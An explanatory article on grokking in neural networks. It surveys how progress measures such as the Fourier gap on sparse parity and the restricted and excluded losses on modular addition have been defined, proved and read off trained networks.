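# Progress measures for grokking: what they track, and why their steady improvement is hard to explain

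## What is grokking, and what is a progress measure?

Grokking is late, abrupt generalisation by a neural network. The network learns its training examples almost perfectly, keeps failing on unseen examples through a long stretch of further training, and then starts to get them right within a comparatively short period. Researchers have looked inside such networks for numbers that change steadily while performance on unseen examples stays flat. They call these numbers progress measures, though they do not all use the term in the same way.

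### Training a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a researcher splits the available examples into a training set and a test set (sometimes called the validation set). The training procedure adjusts the weights using only the training set, so performance on the test set indicates whether the network has learned a rule or only stored answers. In much of the work on grokking, the examples are the entries of a finite table, and the test set is the part the researcher held back. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a difference in source can't explain poor test performance in this setting, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples.

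Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network's top-ranked answer is correct. Loss is a finer measure. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, so it falls as that probability rises. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example, but some wrong answer remains slightly more probable. Accuracy stays at zero while the loss falls from about 4.6 to 0.8.

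Gradient descent is the procedure that changes the weights. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the training loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and it moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Weight decay adds a constant shrinking:

new weights = (1 − λ) × old weights − η × gradient of the training loss

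Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Once the network fits its training data, the gradient is close to zero but the shrinking continues, so the weights can keep moving long after the training score has stopped improving. Most grokking experiments use Adam and AdamW, refinements of this rule that scale the step separately for each weight; AdamW includes weight decay. An epoch is one pass through the training set. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, so researchers can later compute any quantity as it stood at that moment.

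### The first report

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in missing entries in tables for operations such as modular addition, modular division and the composition of permutations. The networks had about 400,000 weights. They received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4.

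Their best-known run concerned division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Zhao measures such delays by dividing the time at which test accuracy passes some threshold by the time at which training accuracy passes it. For this run the ratio is on the order of a thousand, though moving the threshold from 95 to 99 per cent can change it a little.

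The loss curves from the same run suggest that the abruptness is not just an artefact of accuracy, which doesn't improve until the right answer ranks first. Loss is a finer measure, and on the unseen half of the data it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. By this measure, the network was getting worse on unseen data for most of the plateau.

Power and colleagues chose the settings of this run to show how late generalisation can begin. They allowed up to a million steps and used no weight decay, whereas most of their other experiments used weight decay and a tenth as many steps. The delay also depends heavily on the amount of training data. On one table, the composition of permutations of five objects, when they trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the entries, removing one per cent of the training data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50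 per cent. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise roughly together and there is little or no grokking.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the algorithmic tables. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to work out what trained networks compute, describes grokking as occurring almost only in closed domains such as these tables.

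### Two small tasks

Nearly all the detailed work on progress measures uses one of two problems. The first is modular addition, or addition on a clock face with p hours, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 5, the pair (1, 2) gives 3, (1, 4) gives 0 and (3, 4) gives 2. A network trained on these three pairs could store the answers in a lookup table, which wouldn't help it with (2, 4), or it could learn the rule, which gives the correct answer of 1. Either way it would fit the training examples perfectly, so you can't tell which it did from training accuracy.

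Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set up the version that most later papers refer to. They took p = 113, giving 12,769 possible pairs, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of them for 40,000 epochs. Training accuracy reached 100 per cent quickly, but test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 epochs. Unlike in the division run of Power and colleagues, the networks grokked only when trained with weight decay or another form of regularisation, a training pressure that favours some solutions over others regardless of how well they fit the data.

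The second problem is sparse parity. The input is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, at positions the network has to discover. If n = 5 and the hidden positions are 2 and 4, the string (+1, −1, +1, −1, −1) has the label (−1) × (−1) = +1. Flipping the second entry flips the label, but flipping the first doesn't change it.

The task is hard because a partly correct guess scores no better than an entirely wrong one. Someone who guesses positions 2 and 3 has one of the two right, but the product at those positions agrees with the label on exactly half of all strings, the same as if neither position were right. Only the full correct set correlates with the label. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 candidate sets, and scoring the wrong ones doesn't show which are close.

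In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary networks solve small instances anyway, usually after a long plateau followed by a rapid drop in error. Most of their experiments drew fresh examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise and the plateau was not strictly grokking. They observed grokking in a smaller group of runs, where they trained networks repeatedly on a limited sample with weight decay.

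### Writing a function as a sum of waves

Work on modular addition uses the discrete Fourier transform throughout. The transform takes a function on the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, which is a list of p values, and rewrites it as a sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles in p steps. For p = 5, the sum consists of a constant, plus a cosine and a sine wave at each of two frequencies (one and two cycles in five steps). The original five values can be recovered exactly from the five coefficients.

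As an example, take the function that is 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. It equals

(1 + 2 cos(2πx/5) + 2 cos(4πx/5)) / 5

At x = 0 both cosines are 1 and the bracket adds up to 5. At x = 1 it is 1 + 0.618 − 1.618 = 0, and it is also zero at the other points. If x stands for a + b − c, the formula tests whether c is the right answer to a + b on the five-hour clock. The wrap-around needs no special treatment because every wave repeats after five steps. Zhao derives the same identity for any prime p, so a table that looks like p² unrelated facts can be described compactly as a sum of shared waves. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies to choose from, apart from the constant. Sparse parity has its own Fourier analysis, which uses products of coordinates instead of waves.

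### What people have meant by a progress measure

Barak and colleagues introduced the term "progress measures" for numbers, computed from the state of training, that "are predictive of the time to successful convergence". They inferred that such measures must exist because their experiments counted against the idea that training is a random search during the plateau, with the weights wandering until they happen on the hidden coordinates. A random search has no memory, so a run 10,000 steps old would be no nearer to success than a new one, and nothing computed from its weights could reveal how long was left. The definition requires neither smoothness nor causation. A number that jumped about erratically would qualify if one could work out the remaining time from it.

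Nanda and colleagues adapted the idea, looking for metrics that precede the transition, have a causal link to it and vary more smoothly than it does. Their definition no longer requires a metric to predict when the transition will happen, and in their closing discussion they concede that they cannot predict this. They motivate the definition with large language models, whose scores on many benchmarks jump as the models grow while their loss falls smoothly. In their view, the loss does not explain why the jumps happen.

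Since then, the term has been used more loosely. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) attributes to Barak the idea of quantities that vary more smoothly than loss or accuracy, but this is closer to Nanda's wording than to Barak's. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), a progress measure tracks the approach to the final, generalising solution while test loss shows no improvement. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) focuses on whether the internal change appears before test performance changes.

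Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, tried to make Barak's notion exact. They define a progress measure of an event as any function f of the weights and the step number for which there is a second function φ such that φ(f) equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. This definition is precise but probably too broad. Test accuracy satisfies it, with φ as a threshold at 99 per cent, even though researchers sought other measures because test accuracy stays flat during the plateau.

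Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive a progress measure by analysing the completed mechanism at the end of training, and then evaluate it at earlier checkpoints. Such a measure is *a posteriori*. The restricted and excluded losses of Nanda and colleagues are examples, because computing them requires knowing the handful of frequencies that a particular trained network settled on. An *a priori* measure is one that researchers could define and compute before any network had solved the task. One example is the Fourier gap that Barak and colleagues use for sparse parity, a difference in gradient signal between relevant and irrelevant coordinates, which comes from the mathematics of the task. An a posteriori measure can work well for explaining a finished run, but it is no use for a run still in progress unless something learned from earlier runs carries over.

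### Four separate demands

These definitions run together four demands, and a number can meet some of them while failing the rest.

Smoothness is the easiest requirement to meet. The number of training steps rises smoothly in every run, including runs that never generalise, so a smooth curve is weak evidence by itself. Test loss is also a fairer baseline for judging smoothness than accuracy. Accuracy changes only when a top-ranked answer changes, so almost any continuous quantity looks gradual beside it.

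Lead time means the measure moves during the plateau, before test performance does. Barak's original definition requires more than this. A measure could start to rise early in every run, and we still couldn't tell from it whether generalisation was a thousand steps away or a hundred thousand. Also, a researcher who already knows when the transition came, and what the network looked like afterwards, can search for a quantity that happened to move first. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the existing evidence for early warning from network internals is retrospective in this way.

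For a causal connection, the thing measured must help bring about generalisation, not merely accompany it. Testing this requires intervention. Removing a mechanism from a finished network can show that the network relies on it, but to show that the mechanism's formation produced the new ability, one has to interfere with that formation during training and see whether the ability comes sooner, later or not at all. Barez and colleagues illustrate the difference with induction heads, components of language models that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it last time. Experimenters altered the architecture so that the necessary circuit could form more easily. The associated ability then arrived earlier in deeper models, and one-layer models acquired an ability they otherwise never develop.

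The last requirement is an explanation of why training improves the measure. Observing that a curve rose in every run tried does not show that it had to rise. Showing that takes an argument from the update rule, under stated conditions on the network and the data. Gu and colleagues consider this the main gap in the literature. In their view, existing measures describe properties of the weights in the region that weight decay favours, without a proof that weight decay can reach its minimum only if the weights have those properties. Zhao makes a related point about the waves, which is that the existence of a compact solution to modular addition does not prove that gradient descent must find it quickly.

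Nanda and colleagues say they discovered their progress measures empirically, by reverse-engineering a trained network, whereas Barak's group proved that training would amplify a certain mechanism and then defined a progress measure heuristically.

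## How much of the hidden progress has been proved for sparse parity?

Barak and colleagues proved that, for sparse parity, the first gradient of a suitable network contains a weak signal of the hidden coordinates. The learning mechanism they analysed starts from this signal. Their proofs cover much less than their experiments do, and none applies to grokking.

### Wrong guesses give no feedback

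A partly correct guess scores no better than chance. The label y of a string x is the product of its entries at the k hidden positions, which form the set S, and a guessed parity is the product of the entries at the guessed positions. If we multiply the guessed parity by y, any position in both sets drops out, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. Unless the guessed set is exactly S, some entries are left over, and their product averages zero over all strings.

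With n = 50 and k = 3, twenty examples are almost always enough to identify S among the 19,600 possible sets, because each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates. But the problem is hard for learners that work with approximate averages, as gradient descent does. Computer scientists study such learners in the statistical query model, where an algorithm has no access to individual examples and can only query the average of some function, which it receives with an error of up to τ. To find S with T queries, it needs T/τ² to be at least of order nᵏ. It can meet this bound with many queries or with very precise answers.

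Gaussian elimination is a shortcut for noiseless parity that treats the examples as a system of linear equations and solves for S. Networks are very unlikely to be doing this, because the method fails when some labels are wrong, and the networks of Barak and colleagues still learned a parity with n = 50 and k = 3 with 49 per cent of the labels flipped at random.

### Evidence against random search

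Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to the weights' path, and that noise could in principle be driving a random search. The number of training steps doesn't rule this out. Barak and colleagues found that on small instances, the number grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. That is far fewer steps than a blind search over all weight settings would need, but a random search over sets of k positions would also take about nᵏ tries.

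The distribution of finishing times is more informative. If every step had the same small chance of success, early finishes would be the most common, and about 6.7 per cent of runs, or 67,000 in a million, would finish within a tenth of the median time (this figure is a calculation, not one from the paper). An orderly search through a list of candidate sets would also produce early finishes, with about 5 per cent of runs finishing within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none finished in significantly fewer steps than the median, though some took far longer.

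Repeated training runs from the same starting weights, with different random batches, had similar loss curves, whereas changing the starting weights moved the transition a good deal. The starting weights therefore largely determine the finishing time, although nobody has given a formula for predicting it from them. In experiments with widths up to three million, the time to converge levelled off as neurons were added, and the main benefit of width was to make very slow runs rarer. This differs from random search, where a network with ten times as many neurons would test ten times as many candidates per step and should finish about ten times sooner.

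These results are strong evidence against a memoryless search, and so in favour of some progress measure in Barak's sense, but they don't identify a useful one. Barak and colleagues point out that for a program that works through a fixed list of candidates, even the step number counts as a progress measure.

### A faint trace in the first gradient

The positive argument starts from a single neuron. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Give it the correlation loss, which is −y times the output, set all its weights to 1, and take n to be odd so that the entries of x can't sum to zero. If the sum is positive, raising weight i slightly changes the output at the rate xᵢ. If the sum is negative, it changes nothing. The gradient for weight i, averaged over all possible inputs, is therefore

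gᵢ = −average of [ y · xᵢ · M(x) ]

where M(x) is 1 if most entries of x are +1, and 0 otherwise. This average over all inputs is the population gradient, which a learner could compute exactly only with unlimited data.

The product y · xᵢ has k − 1 entries if i is in S, because xᵢ cancels its copy inside y, and k + 1 entries otherwise. So the gradient for a relevant weight depends on how strongly a majority vote correlates with a parity of k − 1 coordinates, while the gradient for an irrelevant weight depends on the vote's correlation with a parity of k + 1 coordinates. When n is large compared with k, the correlation with the smaller parity is stronger.

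The case n = 5, S = {1, 2} is small enough to count by hand. For weight 1, y · x₁ is x₂. Sixteen of the 32 strings have a positive majority, and x₂ is +1 in eleven of those and −1 in five, so the average is (11 − 5)/32 = 3/16 and the gradient is −3/16. For weight 3, y · x₃ is x₁x₂x₃, which is +1 in seven of the sixteen strings and −1 in nine, so the gradient is +1/16. One step of gradient descent therefore raises the two relevant weights by three times as much as it lowers the others. The neuron's gradient distinguishes the right pair even though no single ReLU neuron can compute a parity.

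Barak and colleagues define the Fourier gap to express this in general. The Fourier coefficient of a function f for a set of positions is the average of f times the parity on that set. A function has a Fourier gap of γ at S if

|coefficient for S with one position removed| ≥ |coefficient for S with one position added| + γ

whichever positions one removes and adds. In the five-coordinate example, the gap of M is 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8. For the majority function in general, with outputs of +1 and −1 and an even k, they prove a gap of at least 0.03 × (n − 1)^(−(k−1)/2), provided that n is at least 4k. The gap is thus of order n^(−(k−1)/2). If a learner can estimate every entry of the gradient to within half the gap, the k largest entries are exactly the positions in S. This takes about 1/γ² examples, or n^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors.

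The signal gets weak quickly. For n = 51 and k = 4, the paper's exact formula gives a gradient of about 0.00115 for each relevant weight and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one. The relevant gradients are almost sixteen times larger, but each weight's gradient on a single example is −1, 0 or +1, so a learner would need about a million examples to tell the two kinds apart reliably. For odd k, the signal vanishes in this simple version because majority has no correlation with a parity of an even number of coordinates. The neuron then needs a bias (a constant added to its weighted sum) to break the symmetry.

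### One very precise step

The paper's Theorem 4 extends the argument from a neuron to a network that learns the task. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, with width of order 2ᵏ · k · log(k/ε), where ε is the target loss. The theorem assumes that k is even, that n is odd and large compared with k⁴, and that the starting weights are random signs. The loss is the hinge loss, which is zero once the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Each batch contains on the order of nᵏ · log(n/ε) fresh examples. Under these conditions, SGD brings the expected loss down to ε for every possible S in a number of steps polynomial in the width, n and 1/ε.

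The proof uses an unusual training schedule. At the first step, the weight decay is set high enough to erase the hidden layer's starting weights, leaving only the scaled gradient. In a useful neuron, each relevant weight is now close to 1/(2k) and the others are close to zero. The hidden layer then stays frozen while SGD trains the output weights, which is an easy convex problem. The width includes a factor of 2ᵏ because a neuron is useful only if its random starting signs agree on all the relevant coordinates. The learning rate for the first step also has to be large enough to make up for the weak signal. For n = 51 and k = 4 it is about 109, whereas Barak and colleagues used rates between 0.001 and 1 in their main experiments.

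The theorem shows that the trace exists and is sufficient for learning, but it doesn't show hidden progress, because at that batch size the correct coordinates emerge in a single step, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. It is a plausible extrapolation that an ordinary network accumulates the same trace over thousands of small, noisy steps. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Less Data, Faster Training*. They argue that exploiting the population gradient quickly requires a learning rate so large that numerical limits and the behaviour of the second layer make it impractical, and they saw no strict speed-up when they raised the rate.

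### A network with an exact solution

Barak and colleagues proved much more about an artificial architecture, the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the n coordinates into k equal blocks, computes one weighted sum per block, and multiplies the k sums together. They assume each block contains exactly one of the k relevant coordinates. Under the correlation loss, the population gradient is then zero for every irrelevant weight, because only the product of all k relevant coordinates correlates with the label. For a relevant weight, it is minus the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights.

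Under gradient flow the irrelevant weights never move. If all weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal to each other, and their common value v obeys

v′ = v^(k−1), with v(0) = 1

For k = 3 the equation is v′ = v², and its solution is v = 1/(1 − t). The weight grows slowly at first, then faster and faster, and becomes infinite at t = 1.

An example with three blocks of 10,000 coordinates shows how this affects the error. In each block, the relevant entry contributes +v or −v to the sum, and the 9,999 irrelevant entries contribute noise that is close to normal, with a standard deviation of about 100. If the noise in a block is larger than v in magnitude, the sign of that block's sum is random, which makes the sign of the product of all three sums random too. If q is the probability that the noise in a block is smaller than v in magnitude, then all three blocks meet this condition with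 probability q³, and the network's output is right. Otherwise its output is right half the time, so its error is (1 − q³)/2. The values below are worked examples of the equations, not results from the paper.

| Time t | Relevant weight v | 1/v | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 50.0% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.03 | 49.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 34.1% |
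| 0.995 | 200 | 0.005 | 6.5% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.003 | 0.1% |

The error drops below 49 per cent at about t = 0.971 and below 1 per cent at about t = 0.996. Theorem 6 generalises this result. For k ≥ 3, the error stays above 49 per cent for at least a fraction 1 minus a term of order m^(1−k/2) of the time to perfect accuracy, where m is the block size. With k = 3, blocks a hundred times larger would make the final descent ten times shorter relative to the total time. For random starting weights, the theorem also requires the product of the relevant weights to be positive at the start, which happens with probability one half. The restriction to k ≥ 3 matters because with k = 2 the law becomes v′ = v, ordinary exponential growth, and in the same illustration the error would stay above 49 per cent for only about half of the time it takes to reach 1 per cent.

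In this model, two readings of v are enough to forecast the transition, because 1/v falls in a straight line. It is 0.8 at t = 0.2 and 0.6 at t = 0.4, so it will reach zero at t = 1. The forecast can be made while the error is still indistinguishable from 50 per cent. The observer doesn't need to know S, because the relevant weights are the only ones that move. But the forecast requires having derived the law first. Although v grows smoothly, a straight line through the same two readings of v would predict that the error dips below 49 per cent at around t = 16, and an exponential curve would predict about t = 2.5, both far too late.

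Although the error doesn't reveal the progress here, the exact correlation loss, −v³, does fall from −1 to −8 by t = 0.5. An experimenter would hardly see this, because the network's outputs have a typical size of about a million. An estimate from 8,192 test examples, the number Barak and colleagues used for their curves, would therefore be off by around 11,000. By that calculation, noise would hide the change in loss until t is roughly 0.95.

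Theorem 7 replaces gradient flow with SGD on fresh examples, at any batch size. The proof separates the drift of the relevant weights from the random noise of the batches. With a suitable learning-rate schedule, the noise changes each weight by less than one half throughout the run, with high probability. The irrelevant weights therefore never grow beyond 3/2, while a lower bound on each relevant weight keeps rising. This is the closest the paper comes to proving that a measure must improve during ordinary noisy training. The bound on training time is very loose. For n = 30 and k = 3, it exceeds 17 million steps even before its logarithmic factors, while the networks in the experiments solved instances of that size within 100,000 steps.

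### Small batches and other starting weights

For ordinary networks, the original theory falls short of the experiments in two obvious ways. Theorem 4 needs enormous batches and starting weights that are random signs, but in the experiments training also succeeded with batches of a single example and with uniform or Gaussian starting weights. Extending the proof to those starting weights would require showing that a majority vote with unequal weights also has a large enough Fourier gap. Barak and colleagues left this open, but they computed the gaps exactly for n = 15 and found them comparable to that of plain majority in a fair share of random draws.

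Later work has narrowed the gap in batch size. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) uses sign SGD, in which only the sign of each gradient entry affects the update. With fresh batches of about n^(k−1) examples, a network of width around 2ᵏ needs on the order of k · log n steps to learn the parity, so the total number of queries matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors. The batches are smaller than before by a factor of about n, but still huge unless k is small.

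For XOR, the case of two hidden coordinates, researchers can now follow the weights through training. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) proves that in the early phase, when the network's output is still small, the part of most neurons' weights that points towards the solution grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.25η at each step, where η is the learning rate, while the rest of their weights stays bounded. In this case, a smooth internal quantity must rise before the network works. The growth is exponential, as in the disjoint-PolyNet with k = 2, so the result doesn't cover the explosive growth that produces the most extreme plateaus.

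Two results since 2022 show that random signs are a special case, so one can't assume that a proof for them will carry over to the starting weights people actually use. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that a two-layer ReLU network that starts from random signs can efficiently learn the parity of all, or nearly all, the coordinates, but one that starts from Gaussian weights does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps of noisy gradient descent. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) shows that for majority votes with random weights, the Fourier coefficients are on average exponentially small in the size of the set of coordinates, whereas those of plain majority can be much larger. Neither result contradicts the experiments with k = 3. The second applies only when the hidden set is larger than 72 times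 a logarithm that grows with the size of the problem, which usually means hundreds of coordinates.

Theorists still use the Fourier gap. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) replaces neurons that take input from every coordinate with neurons that each take input from a small pool of s coordinates. The signal is then of order s^(−(k−1)/2), so for k = 3 a pool a hundred times smaller gives a signal about a hundred times stronger. This requires many more neurons, because for every hidden coordinate some pool must contain all the other hidden coordinates. But the training in this theorem also finds S in a single round, with a special update rule, so the theorem doesn't explain the gradual process.

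### What the plotted measures track

Barak and colleagues plot a measure called weight movement alongside their loss curves. It is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. The informal argument for it assumes that the gradient stays roughly what it was at the start, so that each weight performs a random walk with a slight bias. After t steps, the bias has moved the weight by an amount proportional to t, and the noise by an amount proportional to √t. The bias is larger for relevant weights, and its effect eventually exceeds that of the noise. In the example with n = 51 and k = 4, a single relevant weight would need about 380,000 examples, or 12,000 batches of 32, before the bias had moved it as far as the noise.

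Weights also drift further from their initial values when a network trains on pure noise, so Barak and colleagues compare their curves with curves from such training. They find the two clearly distinguishable. They don't try to characterise how the measure should behave, and there is no theorem about it for the ReLU networks they trained. Another weakness is that a maximum over all weights doesn't show which weight moved. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies XOR with an added misleading feature. It proves that the weight on the misleading feature grows first, while the weights on the real features remain an order of magnitude smaller. The largest movement would then reflect progress towards a shortcut. On a related task, deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*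 reports that parameter movement levels off early in training.

The Fourier gap has more theoretical support, but the theory only concerns its value at the start of training. Barak and colleagues also tracked it during training, for a single neuron with a sine-wave activation. Computing it required knowing S and summing over all 2ⁿ inputs. In ten runs, the gap began somewhat below that of plain majority and then grew. They acknowledge that none of their analyses captures this growth. The growth is what most needs a proof, because it makes the gap a measure of progress and not just a favourable starting condition.

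It is also unclear whether we should expect the gap to grow in general. As the weights move away from their starting point, the gradient changes, which could strengthen or weaken the trace in it. The trace became stronger for the sine-wave neuron. But on larger instances, the number of steps rises faster than the power law from small instances predicts, and Barak and colleagues suspect that the same drift of the weights is the cause. A plateau is not inevitable on this task either. Very wide networks that raise each weighted sum to the power k reduced their error steadily from the start, and the paper leaves the reason as an open question.

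### Grokking on a fixed sample

Barak and colleagues' theorems all assume new examples at every step. In their grokking experiments, they instead trained networks of 100 ReLU neurons on a fixed set, in batches of 32, and varied the size of the set and the strength of weight decay. Test error stayed close to training error when the set was large, the network grokked at intermediate sizes, and it never generalised when the set was too small. Stronger weight decay let the network generalise from fewer examples, until the decay was so strong that the network learned nothing.

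The proofs don't carry over to training on a fixed sample, because sampling error behaves differently when data repeat. With fresh batches, the errors are independent, so they average out and leave the bias. A fixed sample has chance correlations that push the weights in the same direction on every pass. Once the network fits the sample, most of the gradient that the argument relies on is also gone. Competing explanations start from other features of training. For instance, Merrill and colleagues attribute grokking on parity to competition between dense and sparse subnetworks, as *To Grok Grokking* (2026) recounts.

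Whether a network groks sparse parity depends on the set-up. In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), networks trained with ordinary SGD and weight decay went through a long plateau on instances such as n = 100 with k = 3, and a modified update of the hidden layer usually removed the delay within a few epochs. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports 15 runs using AdamW, with k = 3 and n between 20 and 40, and test accuracy did not lag behind training accuracy in any of them. A theorem for the fixed-sample case would have to account for both outcomes.

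There are now proofs of grokking in simpler models. *To Grok Grokking* proves it for ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay), but that model has no hidden coordinates to discover. The nearest result on parity itself comes from Liu and colleagues, who studied why repeating a small dataset can speed up learning. With n = 20 and k = 6, a network trained on 16,384 examples converged in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all 1,048,576 possible strings needed more than 2,000. They attribute the speedup to chance correlations in the small sample, which make the second layer grow faster. A larger second layer then speeds up learning in the first.

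They tested this by training on a small set with random labels. The speed-up was comparable, even though such labels contain no information about the hidden coordinates. Measures based on how far weights have moved may therefore mislead, since some of the movement that brings generalisation closer may be unrelated to finding S. Their theorem covers a single neuron with a quadratic activation and k = 2. It analyses training in two phases, first on a small random subset and then on the full population. Because the second phase includes every possible string, the network never has to generalise from a sample it has already memorised.

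## How were measures for modular addition read off a trained network?

Nanda and colleagues' restricted and excluded losses for modular addition depend on a particular account of how the trained network computes its answers. Other researchers have since disputed parts of that account.

### The network and its algorithm

The one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely receives the sequence "a b =" and gives its answer at the equals sign. A learned table, the embedding, turns each number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads carry information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, where a hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes it. The network then computes 113 scores, or logits, one for each possible answer c. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the probabilities.

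Each training step used all of the roughly 3,830 training pairs, so an epoch was a single step. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. AdamW multiplies these two numbers, so the decay shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent per step.

The algorithm they found treats each number as an angle. Pick a frequency k and let w = 2πk/113. The network then does the following:

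1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which place a and b on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the hidden layer combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
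4. The network adds up these waves for a handful of frequencies to get the logit for c.

Nanda and colleagues call this Fourier multiplication. Step 3 needs no further multiplication of inputs, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store. The attention heads do part of the multiplication for step 2. Each head multiplies the information it carries by a weight that depends on the inputs. In two of the four heads, both factors were waves of the same frequency, so their product supplied the kind of terms step 2 needs. The other two heads mainly made the embedding larger.

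A single frequency would be enough in principle, since cos(w(a+b−c)) reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. Adding frequency 35 widens the margin, because the same answer scores −0.990 there. An answer that is off by 16 still scores high at both frequencies (0.99 and 0.96), so a third is needed to separate it clearly from the correct answer.

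### Evidence for the algorithm

When Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had a noticeable size. Five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) also appeared in the later parts of the network, and these are its key frequencies.

They then checked how well waves at those frequencies matched the network's internal values. The usual measure is variance explained, the share of the variation that an approximation reproduces. The network has about 1.4 million logits, one for every combination of a, b and c, and a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of their variance. In the hidden layer, a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. The output weights project the hidden layer onto ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b))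 explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance.

Nanda and colleagues also altered the trained network and measured its loss again, because a close match doesn't show that the network relies on the waves.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their wave approximations | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
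| Remove everything from the logits except the key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions this one did worse than guessing. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The improvements in the middle of the table are small in absolute terms, because the loss was already almost zero. They mostly indicate that the parts the researchers removed did not help the network.

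Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, gave the same result with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. The other two each shared one frequency with the first network.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Both measures take the ablations, or removals, that Nanda and colleagues had performed on the finished network and apply them to earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss estimates how well a checkpoint would do if it used only the key frequencies. To compute it:

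1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs. For each answer c, this gives a 113 × 113 table of logits.
2. Use a two-dimensional Fourier transform to rewrite each table as a sum of waves in a and b.
3. Keep the constant and twenty other terms, and set the rest to zero. The twenty are the four products of a cosine or sine in a with a cosine or sine in b, for each of the five key frequencies.
4. Transform back and compute the loss from the filtered logits.

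The third step requires the finished network. Nanda and colleagues obtained the list of frequencies from its output weights. The list differs from run to run, so they had to find it again for every run they analysed.

The first step also requires the held-out inputs. The transform runs over the whole table, so every filtered logit is a kind of average that includes the network's behaviour on pairs outside the training set. This requirement is easy to meet in modular addition, where anyone can list all the inputs, but most tasks have no such list.

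Averaging over the whole table also makes the filter effective. The filter keeps only 21 of 12,769 terms, so an isolated error on one unseen pair almost disappears. Correct answers stored for the training pairs disappear less completely, because they all line up with the same waves. Suppose a network were a pure lookup table, with a logit of 20 for the right answer on every training pair and zero everywhere else. By a rough calculation, the filtered logits would favour the right answer by about half a point on average, even on pairs outside the training set. Restricted loss could therefore fall slightly early in training even if the network had learned no general rule.

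The excluded loss uses the opposite filter. It removes only the key frequencies from the logits and measures the loss on the training pairs alone. Stored answers should be spread thinly over all the Fourier terms, so removing a few terms should hardly affect a network that has memorised its training data. A network that fits the same data by Fourier multiplication should do very badly. A rise in the excluded loss therefore counts as progress, because it means the network has come to depend more on the key frequencies.

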